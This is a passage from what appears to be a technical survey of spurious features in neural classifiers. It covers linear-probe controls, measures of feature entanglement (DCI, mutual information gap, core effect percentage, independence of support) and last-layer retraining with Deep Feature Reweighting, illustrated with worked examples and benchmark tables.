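The stacked images from the previous section come from Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes datasets. The top half of each image shows a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half determines the label and shows a handwritten seven or nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNets from random weights and fitted the probes on a group-balanced set. The probes did badly only on the cars and trucks, and only when the top digit matched the label in every training image. Whenever the top digit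 matched the label in every training image, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions.

To tell how much training contributed to these results, we need to know how well a probe would do on features that never learned the task. The simplest control is an untrained network of the same design, since even random filters can preserve enough of an easy pattern for a linear classifier to find. Only the accuracy above this baseline is evidence of learning. As a stricter control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top half of each image, so that no coats or trucks appeared in training, and fitted the same probes to those features. The probes scored 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on cars and trucks.

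This control changes the conclusion for perfect correlation. On sevens and nines, the probe reached about 99% with the networks trained on the full images, clearly beating the control. On clothing it did only about as well as the control, so its high score there isn't evidence that the network had learned anything about coats and dresses. The filters of a network that can tell zeros from ones happen to work for clothing too. At 95% and 99% correlation, the probes beat the control on all three versions, and these are the results that support the claim that networks learn core features they barely use.

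These results don't contradict Shah and colleagues, who measured only the networks' predictions, and only at a correlation of 100%. The results of Hermann and Lampinen (2020) are harder to reconcile with them. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen also decoded features from networks' activations at different correlation strengths, on other synthetic datasets, and found that the networks sometimes failed to represent predictive features. So suppression does happen, but the three versions of Dominoes are too few to show how much harder the core feature has to be for networks to suppress it.

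### How much ImageNet pretraining explains

The Waterbirds networks above started from ImageNet weights, which already encode a good deal about birds. To measure how much this contributes, Kirichenko and colleagues left out either the pretraining or the training on the task's own images, then fitted a head on balanced data. They did the same for CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs where the label is whether the hair is blond and the spurious feature is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

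| Data used to train the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task's own images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task's own images only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining accounts for nearly all of the result. Features never fitted to the dataset come within about four points of the best result, and features learned from its 4,795 images alone are barely better than guessing in the worst group. So Waterbirds is weak evidence that standard training learns core features alongside spurious ones. CelebA is better evidence, since pretraining adds only about three points there. An untrained network would still be a useful control, because hair colour is a simple property that even random filters may preserve.

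### Encoded but not used

Because the head is linear, there is an exact check of whether it uses a feature that a probe can read. Suppose again that $h = a\,c + b\,s$. A head with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot h = (w \cdot a)\,c + (w \cdot b)\,s$$

so it uses the spurious feature exactly when $w \cdot b$ is not zero. To estimate $b$ for a cue with values of ±1, take two groups that share a core feature and halve the difference between their average top-layer features.

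Comparing the head's weights with the probe's instead can mislead. Let $h_1 = c + s$ and $h_2 = s$. The probe for $s$ reads the second unit and has weights $(0, 1)$. A head with weights $(1, -1)$ computes $h_1 - h_2 = c$, so it doesn't use $s$, even though it gives weight to the unit that the probe reads. Adding 1 to that unit alone lowers the head's score by 1, and an experimenter who did this would wrongly infer that the head relies on $s$. Increasing $s$ itself raises both units equally and leaves the score unchanged.

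Deeper in a network, what happens to a feature depends on later nonlinear layers, and no such simple formula applies. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that for this reason linear separability in a layer is necessary but not sufficient for the network to use a feature. It is not sufficient because a later layer can multiply the difference between the two kinds of input by zero. The claim that it is necessary is less secure, since the proof assumes that some single unit is active for only one of the two kinds.

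They propose fitting probes to centroids instead of activations. For a part of the network with Jacobian $J$ (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs), the centroid at a given image is $J^\top \mathbf{1}$, the sum of the rows of $J$. It describes how the network processes the image at that point, rather than where the image lies among the activations. They tested this on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, which they tinted with ten colours. A probe on the activations could recover the colour even when it was random and useless for the task, whereas a probe on the centroids could recover it only to the extent that it was relevant to the label.

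This is a promising way to separate encoded features from used ones, but it has to be applied to a nonlinear part of the network. The head's Jacobian is $W$ for every image, so its centroid never varies. Walker and colleagues also use "spurious" differently from how it is used for Waterbirds. They call a feature spurious when the network represents it without using it, so colour that predicts the label isn't spurious in their sense, though it is in the Waterbirds sense.

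Researchers often treat interventions on activations as stronger evidence than probes. They run a network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, learns which direction to copy. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a test can succeed for a feature the network doesn't use, when the learned direction combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

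Their thought experiment concerns a language model that picks "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. Suppose that $n$ controls the verb, with negative values giving "is", and that an extra unit $g$ is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections. Now copy the combination $(n+g)/\sqrt{2}$ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, and leave $(n-g)/\sqrt{2}$ as it was. If both sentences have the same $n$, the new value is

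$$n' = n + \frac{g_{\text{woman}} - g_{\text{man}}}{2} = n + 1$$

With $n = -0.5$, the verb changes from "is" to "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb's number, although the network does not use $g$.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, one direction seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition, and copying it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%. If all pairs of final digits are equally common, 45% of sums need a carry, so removing a real carry feature should lower accuracy by far more than 0.3 points. The main reservation, which they mention, is that models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

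Their experiments are on the hidden layers of language models, and they only speculate that probes have a similar weakness. The example with $h_1 = c + s$ and $h_2 = s$ shows that a top layer with a linear head can also have this weakness. An intervention test is therefore more convincing if removing the direction also harms the behaviour it supposedly explains and removing random directions does not.

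### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Without group labels, the head's weights can narrow the search. For each class $k$, Singla and Feizi score unit $j$ by its average contribution to the class score,

$$\bar{h}_j\,W_{kj}$$

where $\bar{h}_j$ is the unit's average over the training images that the network assigns to the class. They kept the five highest-scoring of the 2,048 units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit. Their network was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. The units of such networks are usually easier to interpret.

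For each pair of class and unit, five crowd workers looked at the five images that most activated the unit, with heatmaps, and at versions edited to activate it more. They judged whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, affecting 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five units were spurious. The heatmaps of these units also provided the masks for the noise test.

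The search can miss spurious features. The fourth- and fifth-ranked units were spurious more often than the higher-ranked ones, so looking further down the list would probably turn up more. Singla and Feizi also warn that heatmaps may not reveal cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

Single units are a poor choice when several factors share a unit. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses directions instead. It multiplies each unit's activation by the unit's weight for the class, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these products vary most among the class's training images. This suits cues that appear in only some of the images. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. One of the principal components isolates it, but Singla and Feizi's method missed it because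 the top five units for that class responded to similar images. One person needed about 13 hours to inspect ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful features, which trigger the class even when the object is absent. Ordinary accuracy by group can't detect these, because every image in a normal test set shows one of the objects. So they collected real photographs of the cue alone, such as feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and eucalyptus without koalas. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the networks still classified these photographs as "hummingbird".

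Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. A network's score is the probability that it rates the class as more likely for a real image of the class than for a photograph of the cue alone, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.910 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes themselves. Networks pretrained on even larger datasets did no better. Broader pretraining therefore reduces reliance on these cues but doesn't eliminate it. The scores are useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often the errors occur in practice, because a photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified it.

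Newer methods try to reduce the human work or the access they need:

- *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a prediction for a single image through a vision transformer, picks out the spurious feature and removes it. The network then relied less on the cue in other images of the class too, which is evidence of use and not just of encoding.
- Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. This revealed small patches acting as cues that ordinary heatmaps had missed.
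- *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the network's output probabilities. It refines a text description until images generated from it strongly excite a class. For "baseball player", general signs of outdoor sport mattered more than anything specific to baseball.
- *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe units in words. Its descriptions agreed well with those of an earlier method for classes that depend mainly on core features.
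- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks automatically for concepts that a network relies on for a class but that rarely accompany it in less biased images. It recovered graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds, both of which researchers already knew about.

Rediscovering known cues is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show how a method performs on unknown ones. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, come closer to testing that. Using a frozen network and ordinary class labels, they recovered the known cues on Waterbirds and on coloured digits. On CelebA, the directions they found only partly matched recorded gender. Suppressing the top-ranked directions still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points, so gender labels alone would not have fully described what the network was using.

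## Measuring whether dimensions are entangled

Measuring entanglement means examining the units themselves rather than accuracy, because a linear head can often undo the mixing. The measures differ mainly in what they require: labels for the factors of variation, images with parts that a researcher can swap, a person to look at pictures, or only the features.

### DCI: scores for labelled factors

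Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, observed that visual inspection was still the standard way to judge disentanglement. They proposed three scores instead: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI for short. All three come from the same fitted models:

1. Collect images with a label for each of $K$ factors, such as shape, size and lighting.
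2. For each factor, train a model that predicts it from all the units.
3. Read off how much each model relies on each unit. Call the importance of unit $i$ for factor $j$ $R_{ij}$.

The disentanglement of unit $i$ depends on how its importances divide among the factors:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

The sum is the negative of an entropy, so $D_i$ is 1 when the unit matters for only one factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. With two factors and importances of 0.5 each, the score is $1 + \log_2 0.5 = 0$. With importances of 0.9 and 0.1, it is $1 - 0.137 - 0.332$, or about 0.53, which is low for a unit that matters mostly for one factor.

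Dividing by the unit's total importance is essential. Otherwise, a unit with an importance of 0.001 for each of four factors would score above 0.97, although it favours none of them.

The overall score is an average over units, each weighted by its share of the total importance. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) notes that irrelevant units therefore contribute almost nothing. This matters for a top layer of 2,048 units, because most of them may have little to do with the few labelled factors.

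Completeness applies the same formula to a factor instead of a unit. It divides the importances for one factor by their sum over all $d$ units and takes logarithms to base $d$. Completeness is 1 when only one unit is important for predicting the factor and 0 when all units are equally important. Informativeness measures how accurately the models predict the factors.

### Many factors in one unit, or one factor in many

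Disentanglement and completeness detect different faults. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the shape of a bird's bill and the webbing of its feet, and suppose that they are independent and equally variable. If the models are linear and divide the importance evenly between identical units, three small top layers have these scores:

| Units | Disentanglement | Completeness | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
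| $h_1 = c_1 + c_2$, with $h_2$ unrelated to both | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| $h_1 = c_1$, $h_2 = c_1$, $h_3 = c_2$ | 1 | 0.68 | 100% |
| $h_1 = c_1 + c_2$, $h_2 = c_1 - c_2$ | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When the sum $c_1 + c_2$ is the only useful unit, completeness is perfect because each factor depends on just one unit, but a high value could come from either the bill or the feet. When two units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy the bill shape, each is easy to read and the only fault is redundancy. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) calls this an overcomplete code. The redundancy matters mainly for removing a factor, since deleting $h_1$ would leave the bill shape in $h_2$. A layer with both the sum and the difference mixes the factors within each unit and also spreads each factor over two units.

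The 0.68 depends on the type of model. Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, tends to put all the weight on one of two near-identical units, which would make completeness 1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, would divide the importance more evenly. Eastwood and Williams used both types, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used boosted trees fitted to 10,000 examples. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* found the scores very sensitive to how the models were fitted. DCI scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the models were fitted in the same way.

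Informativeness has a similar problem, because a flexible model can recover a factor from units that encode it very indirectly. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a score called explicitness, which is high when simple models already predict the factors well. For top-layer features that will feed a linear head, it makes sense to use a linear model from the start.

The score also depends on the number of labelled factors. A unit that depends equally on two factors scores 0 if they are the only two, but 0.70 if there are ten, even though it is no easier to read. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) raises a different objection to entropy, arguing that a unit should score high if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly. With four factors, importances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.32, while 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 give 0.56. The unit with a strong second factor gets the higher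 score, although its readings are arguably more misleading. The paper also describes a representation that meets its own criterion for disentanglement but has a DCI score of only 0.6.

DCI's most serious limit is that it covers only the labelled factors. If the labels record fur and pose but not lighting, a unit that mixes fur with lighting can still get a perfect disentanglement score. Correlated factors cause the opposite error, making a disentangled unit look entangled. If bird type is correlated with background and the top layer encodes only the background, a model that predicts bird type from that layer will rely on the background, so a unit that responds only to water will appear to encode both factors. Balanced data prevent this, as they do for linear probes.

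### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap in 2018. It also needs labelled factors, but not a model for predicting them. The mutual information $I(h_i; z_j)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about factor $z_j$ from knowing the value of unit $h_i$. For each factor, the score compares the most informative unit with the runner-up and divides the difference by the factor's entropy:

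$$\frac{I(h_{\text{best}}; z_j) - I(h_{\text{runner-up}}; z_j)}{H(z_j)}$$

The average over all factors is the mutual information gap. For continuous units, researchers usually estimate the information by sorting activations into bins.

Suppose $c$ and $s$ are independent cues, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If one unit equals $c$ and another equals $s$, the gap is 1. If the units equal $c+s$ and $c-s$, each contains half a bit of information about each cue, and the gap is 0.

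But a gap of 1 doesn't guarantee disentangled units. Let $h_1 = 2c + s$ and let $h_2$ be noise. The four possible values of $h_1$ (3, 1, −1 and −3) determine both cues, and $h_2$ contains no information about either. The gap is therefore 1 for both cues, even though a single unit encodes both. The formula compares units for a given factor, but not factors for a given unit, so it is closer to a measure of completeness than of disentanglement. Two identical copies of $c$ would reduce the gap for $c$ to 0.

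### Swapping parts of the input

A unit can predict a factor without responding to it, if it responds to something correlated with that factor. Chew and Wang measure the response directly, using images in which they can replace the core part or the spurious part separately. The effect of the core part on an image $x$ is

$$E_{\text{core}}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x \text{ with the core part of another image})\rVert_1$$

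where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes. The output $f$ can be a single unit, a whole feature map (a filter's grid of responses before pooling) or the class scores. $E_{\text{spu}}(x)$ is the same quantity for the spurious part. The Core Effect Percentage (CEP) averages the core part's share over images:

$$\text{CEP} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x)+E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right]\times 100\%$$

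A CEP near 100% indicates reliance on the core part, a CEP near 0% indicates reliance on the spurious part, and a CEP near 50% indicates entanglement. For the two-cue classifier with log-odds of $2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$, reversing the core cue changes the output by 4.40 and reversing the spurious cue changes it by 5.88, so the CEP is 43%.

Chew and Wang applied this to stacked Dominoes images, with photographs from all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the core part and handwritten digits as the spurious part. The digit matched the class in about 95% of training images. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50 with 512 top-layer units, from random weights. After standard training, many whole feature maps had values around 50%, but single locations within those maps often had values close to 0% or 100%. Core and spurious information were therefore still mostly separate at single locations,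 and average pooling combined them in the same units.

For the class scores, they report these values:

| Network | CEP of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Trained on images where the digit doesn't predict the class | 95.6% |
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Standard training, then a new head fitted to balanced data | 81.6% |

The practical ceiling is 95.6% rather than 100%, because swapping the digits slightly changes a network's scores even when the digits are useless to it. Retraining the head closed a little under half of the gap to that ceiling. Replacing average pooling with an attention layer raised the value to 95.2%, which supports the claim that pooling was the main obstacle on these images.

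Dominoes favours this finding because the core and spurious parts of each image never overlap. In coloured digits, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, and Chew and Wang's attention layer did about as well there as a retrained head. Pooling can't be the main cause of mixing when the features are already mixed at each location.

A CEP of 50% is also ambiguous, because the unit might respond equally to both parts in every image, or only to the core part in half of the images and only to the spurious part in the rest. The lesion-and-patch units that Le and colleagues found are of the second kind. The values for each image would distinguish the two cases.

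The predictions can have a much higher CEP than the units they are computed from. If each swap reverses a cue, the units $c+s$ and $c-s$ both have a CEP of 50%, but half their sum has a CEP of 100%. The CEPs of the units matter for interpreting the units, and the CEP of the predictions matters for using the classifier.

### Without labels: filling the box

Wang and Jordan propose a test that needs only the features. It starts from Suter and colleagues' causal definition, under which the dimensions of a disentangled representation correspond to features that generate the image and do not causally affect one another. These features may still be correlated, because a common cause can influence several of them. In Wang and Jordan's example, an animal's genes affect both its fur colour and its number of legs.

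A direct check would change one feature and see whether the others respond. A dataset of ordinary images can't settle this, since a correlation might come from a causal link or from a common cause. However, causal separation also has a consequence that such data can test. Wang and Jordan assume that the common cause $C$ can make a feature's values more or less likely but can't make any of them impossible. They call this assumption positivity. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ don't affect each other, their joint density is

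$$p(z_1, z_2) = \int p(z_1 \mid C)\,p(z_2 \mid C)\,p(C)\,dC$$

For any values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ that can occur, positivity makes both conditional densities greater than zero whatever $C$ is, so the integral is also greater than zero. Every combination of these values can therefore occur, however rarely. On a scatter plot, the two features fill a rectangle, even if most of the points lie near a diagonal. With more features, they fill a box.

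Waterbirds is an example: bird type and background are strongly correlated, but all four combinations occur.

The independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures how far the data are from filling the box. The support of a representation is the set of values it can take. After rescaling every dimension to run from 0 to 1, and provided each dimension can take every value in between, the score is

$$\text{IOSS} = \sup_{u \in [0,1]^d}\ \inf_{z \in \text{support}}\ \lVert u - z \rVert$$

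This is the greatest distance from any point in the box to the nearest possible data point. It is 0 if the data fill the box.

For an example, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that they fill a square. The mixed units $c_1 + c_2$ and $c_1 - c_2$ fill the same square turned by 45 degrees and enlarged. Rescaling turns this into a diamond whose corners touch the midpoints of the unit square's sides. The four corners of the unit square are empty. The point of the diamond nearest to the corner $(0,0)$ is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, so

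$$\text{IOSS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{16}} \approx 0.35$$

The two mixed units have a correlation of exactly zero, so a test that looked only for correlation would miss the mixing.

To estimate the score from $n$ examples, Wang and Jordan draw random points $u_k$ in the box, find each point's nearest example and report the largest of these distances. The journal version of their paper prints the formula as $\max_k \min_i (U_k - Z_{ij})^2$. This doesn't match their definition, because it squares the difference and has no sum over the dimensions $j$. A version that does match is

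$$\max_{k}\ \min_{i}\ \sqrt{\sum_{j} (u_{kj} - \bar z_{ij})^2}$$

where $\bar z_{ij}$ is the rescaled value. Leaving out only the square root would give the diamond a score of 0.125 instead of 0.35. It wouldn't change which of two representations scores higher, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Estimates from real samples don't reach 0 even for disentangled features. On dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, the true shape, scale and orientation scored 0.13. They scored 0.14 in a subset where they were highly correlated, while nonlinear mixtures of them scored 0.27.

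This floor rises quickly with the number of dimensions. If all 2,048 units of a top layer were independent and uniform, two random points in the box would typically be about 18 apart, so a few thousand images would leave almost all of it empty. Testing pairs of units is more practical. Wang and Jordan cite a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues that supports this: if the representation is a linear mixture of the true factors and every pair of dimensions has independent support, the dimensions are the true factors up to order, scale and shift. Wang and Jordan's 2022 preprint instead has their own theorem for some nonlinear mixtures, revised after colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier version.

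### What the box test can't show

The test can show that a representation is entangled, but not that it is disentangled. If the cues $c$ and $s$ take values of ±1 and the units are $h_1 = c$ and $h_2 = c\,s$, all four combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ occur, so the box is full and the score is 0. Yet $h_2$ is entangled, because it shows only whether the two cues agree. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that a suitable transformation can often give any set of factors independent support. They also point out that the test is uninformative for features with unlimited range. For example, two independent normal variables cover the whole plane both before and after a rotation.

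Rejection depends on positivity, which doesn't always hold. Wang and Jordan give the example of skin colour and skin texture. If the common cause includes detailed genetic information, it may rule out some skin colours, so the possible combinations of the two traits may not fill a rectangle even if neither trait affects the other. In a sample they drew from CelebA, moustaches appear only on men. A unit for moustaches and a unit for gender would therefore leave one corner of the rectangle empty and fail the test, even if each unit were perfectly easy to interpret. Units for bird type and background would also fail on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird.

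Rare features cause a similar problem. Suppose two independent ReLU units are each active in 1% of images. Both are active in only one image in 10,000, so the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would more likely than not include no such image. The scatter plot would then be L-shaped, and the score could be close to 1. A rejection is therefore convincing only if the dataset is large and varied enough to give the missing combinations a fair chance of appearing.

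The causal definition can also differ from what a user wants. Wang and Jordan treat "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" as entangled, because rabbits don't appear in the sea. Someone who only wants to know what each unit means would be happy with one unit for rabbits and another for the sea.

### Inspecting units by eye

A much simpler method is to collect the images that activate a unit most and see what they have in common. In 2017, Bau and colleagues automated this with Network Dissection, which uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each filter in a convolutional network, it marks the locations where the response is among the filter's top 0.5%, then compares these regions with the outlines. It scores each match as the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. A filter counts as a detector for its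 best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

The method gives evidence that the axes of a real network are not arbitrary. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer, fewer of its dimensions matched a concept, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Something in the architecture or training procedure must therefore favour some axes, even though the loss alone doesn't determine them.

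However, a match is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. A filter still passes the 0.04 threshold if its marked region covers the whole concept and is 24 times as large as the concept. Naming the filter after its best match also hides any second-best match. Because the method compares locations, it applies to feature maps before pooling, not directly to the pooled units.

The most active images can also mislead because they show only the extreme end of a unit's range. Suppose a unit's value rises by 10 when an image contains a freight car and by 5 when it contains graffiti. Freight cars appear in 1% of the images and graffiti in 40%, and the two never appear together. Graffiti then accounts for about 90% of the variation in the unit's value, but in a set of 10,000 images, the 100 most active all show freight cars, so a viewer would call the unit a freight-car detector.

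Correlations between features add to the problem. If a unit responds only to water, about 85% of the Waterbirds training images that activate it contain a waterbird, so someone could easily mistake it for a waterbird detector. In the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced, the share is 22%, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. It therefore helps to inspect units on balanced images, and to include images with moderate and low activations as well as the highest. A good way to check a proposed name is to have someone use it to predict the unit's value on new images.

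### How far the measures agree

Locatello and colleagues compared six disentanglement scores across a large collection of trained models. Five of the scores correlated with one another on dSprites, but only mildly on more realistic datasets. The sixth sometimes correlated negatively with the others. So a model that does well on one score may not do well on another.

Wang and Jordan tested measures that need no labels on data where the right answer was known. They took the true factors of four image datasets and kept subsets of the data in which the factors had correlations above 0.8. To make entangled versions, they added to each factor a random third-order polynomial of all the factors. The table shows how often each measure gave the true factors a better score than the mixtures.

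| Measure | MPI3D | SmallNORB | dSprites | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of support | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Total correlation | 85.8% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Wasserstein dependency | 95.6% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 96.4% |

Total correlation and Wasserstein dependency both measure departures from statistical independence. On three of the datasets, total correlation was right much less often than the half expected from guessing. It usually gave the better score to the mixtures because the true factors were so strongly correlated. Among the measures that don't use labels, independence of support was the most reliable overall, though Wasserstein dependency did better on Cars3D. The intervention robustness score of Suter and colleagues, which uses the labels, was right every time. These comparisons all used known factors and artificial mixtures, so they don't show how well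 the measures would work on the units of a trained classifier.

Chew and Wang's second measure is the share of a prediction's heatmap that falls on the core half of the image. Retraining the head raised the CEP of the predictions by 11.7 percentage points but the heatmap share by only 3.2 points, from 66.8% to 70.0%. The measures also rank two extensions differently. Retraining the last convolutional layer together with the head gave a CEP of 85.7% and a heatmap share of 79.6%, while adding a hidden layer to the head gave 83.0% and 82.5%. The CEP is the better measure here because it measures actual changes in the output, while a heatmap only estimates which regions mattered.

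Scores based on prediction can also disagree with the results of intervening on the features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found high disentanglement but low completeness for dimensions that sparse autoencoders had learned from language models. When they increased the dimension most correlated with one concept, such as positive sentiment, unrelated concepts often changed too. The disentanglement formula in their main text doesn't divide by each dimension's total importance. If their calculation also left out that step, the scores would be inflated. Even if the scores are correct, DCI only measures what a dimension predicts, so finding out what happens when the dimension is changed requires an intervention.

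### Choosing a measure

The group tests in the previous section matter more than any measure of entanglement if a user only needs accurate predictions. DCI is the best starting point for interpreting single units, provided labels exist for the factors likely to mix. For a top layer, a linear model fitted to balanced data is a suitable way to compute DCI, and the scores of individual units are more useful than the average. The mutual information gap can reasonably supplement DCI by checking whether a factor has its own unit.

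If the concern is one known spurious feature, swapping it in the image is more informative than predicting it from the top layer. The Waterbirds dataset suits this because a researcher can paste the same bird onto a different background. In photographs of faces, swapping gender while keeping everything else fixed is much harder, and a poor edit would change other features too.

When there are no labels and the images can't be edited, the independence-of-support score can be used to find suspicious pairs of units. Testing every pair in a ResNet-50 would take about 2.1 million tests, so it makes sense to start with the units that have the largest weights in the head. The next step is to look for images that belong in the empty corner for each suspicious pair. If such images exist but the units never take those values together, the units are probably mixed. If no such images could exist, rejecting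 independence of support is not evidence about whether the units are readable.

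## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A linear probe fitted to balanced data is a classifier, so it can replace a head that relies on a spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues developed this idea into Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which keeps the features from standard training and retrains only the head. The head has so few parameters that a few hundred images may be enough to fit it.

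### The procedure

1. **Train the network.** Run standard training on the whole training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. **Balance a held-out set.** Take images that the network has not trained on and whose groups are known. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. **Compute the features.** Run these images through the frozen network and rescale each unit to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
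4. **Fit a new head.** Use logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of the weights.
5. **Average.** Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, then average the ten sets of weights.

With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The L1 penalty can set many weights to exactly zero, and its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues used each benchmark's validation set as the held-out set. They fitted heads on one half with seven values of $\lambda$, chose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted on the full set.

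On Waterbirds, each balanced draw has 532 images for 2,048 units, so the head can easily overfit. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty that pushes some weights to zero and 87.7% without it. Zero weights may not be essential, though, since LaBonte and colleagues got 92.4% with a fixed penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them.

Averaging heads trained on different balanced draws makes use of more examples from the larger groups, since each draw uses only 133 of the 466 validation images of landbirds on water. Because the heads are linear, averaging their weights gives the same scores as averaging their outputs. On CelebA, a single draw gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

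### Results on four benchmarks

Papers on this subject commonly use four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Its training set has 162,770 photographs, and 94% of the blond people in them are women. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images.

The other two benchmarks use text. In MultiNLI, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation such as "never" in the second sentence. In the training data, 76% of the pairs with such a negation are contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a gender, religion or other identity. About 16% of the training comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

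Retraining the last layer is usually compared with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which trains the whole network to reduce the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO gives groups with high losses more weight during training, so it needs a group label for every training example.

Kirichenko and colleagues report these accuracies, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for images and a pretrained BERT for text:

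| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: Group DRO | Mean: standard | Mean: DFR | Mean: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

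DFR comes within about three points of Group DRO on every dataset and takes far less computation. The small differences on CelebA mean little because its test set has only 180 blond men, which gives the accuracy for that group a standard error of about 2.4 points.

The new head lowers mean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But this mean weights the groups by their share of the training data, so using the spurious feature raises it. Le and colleagues repeated the experiment on Waterbirds and report each group's accuracy, so the mean can be calculated with either training-set or test-set weights. With training-set weights, the new head lowers the mean from 98.1% to 95.3%. With weights from the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced, the same predictions raise it from 91.2% to 93.5%. Whether retraining lowers mean accuracy therefore depends on how often the spurious correlation will hold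 where people use the classifier.

Other researchers have largely reproduced the main result. Le and colleagues got 92.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and LaBonte and colleagues got 87.0% on CelebA and 70.8% on MultiNLI, the last about four points below Kirichenko and colleagues' original figure. LaBonte and colleagues' CivilComments result can't be compared with the original, because they take the worst of four groups and Kirichenko and colleagues take the worst of 16 overlapping groups.

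### Why the new head needs held-out images

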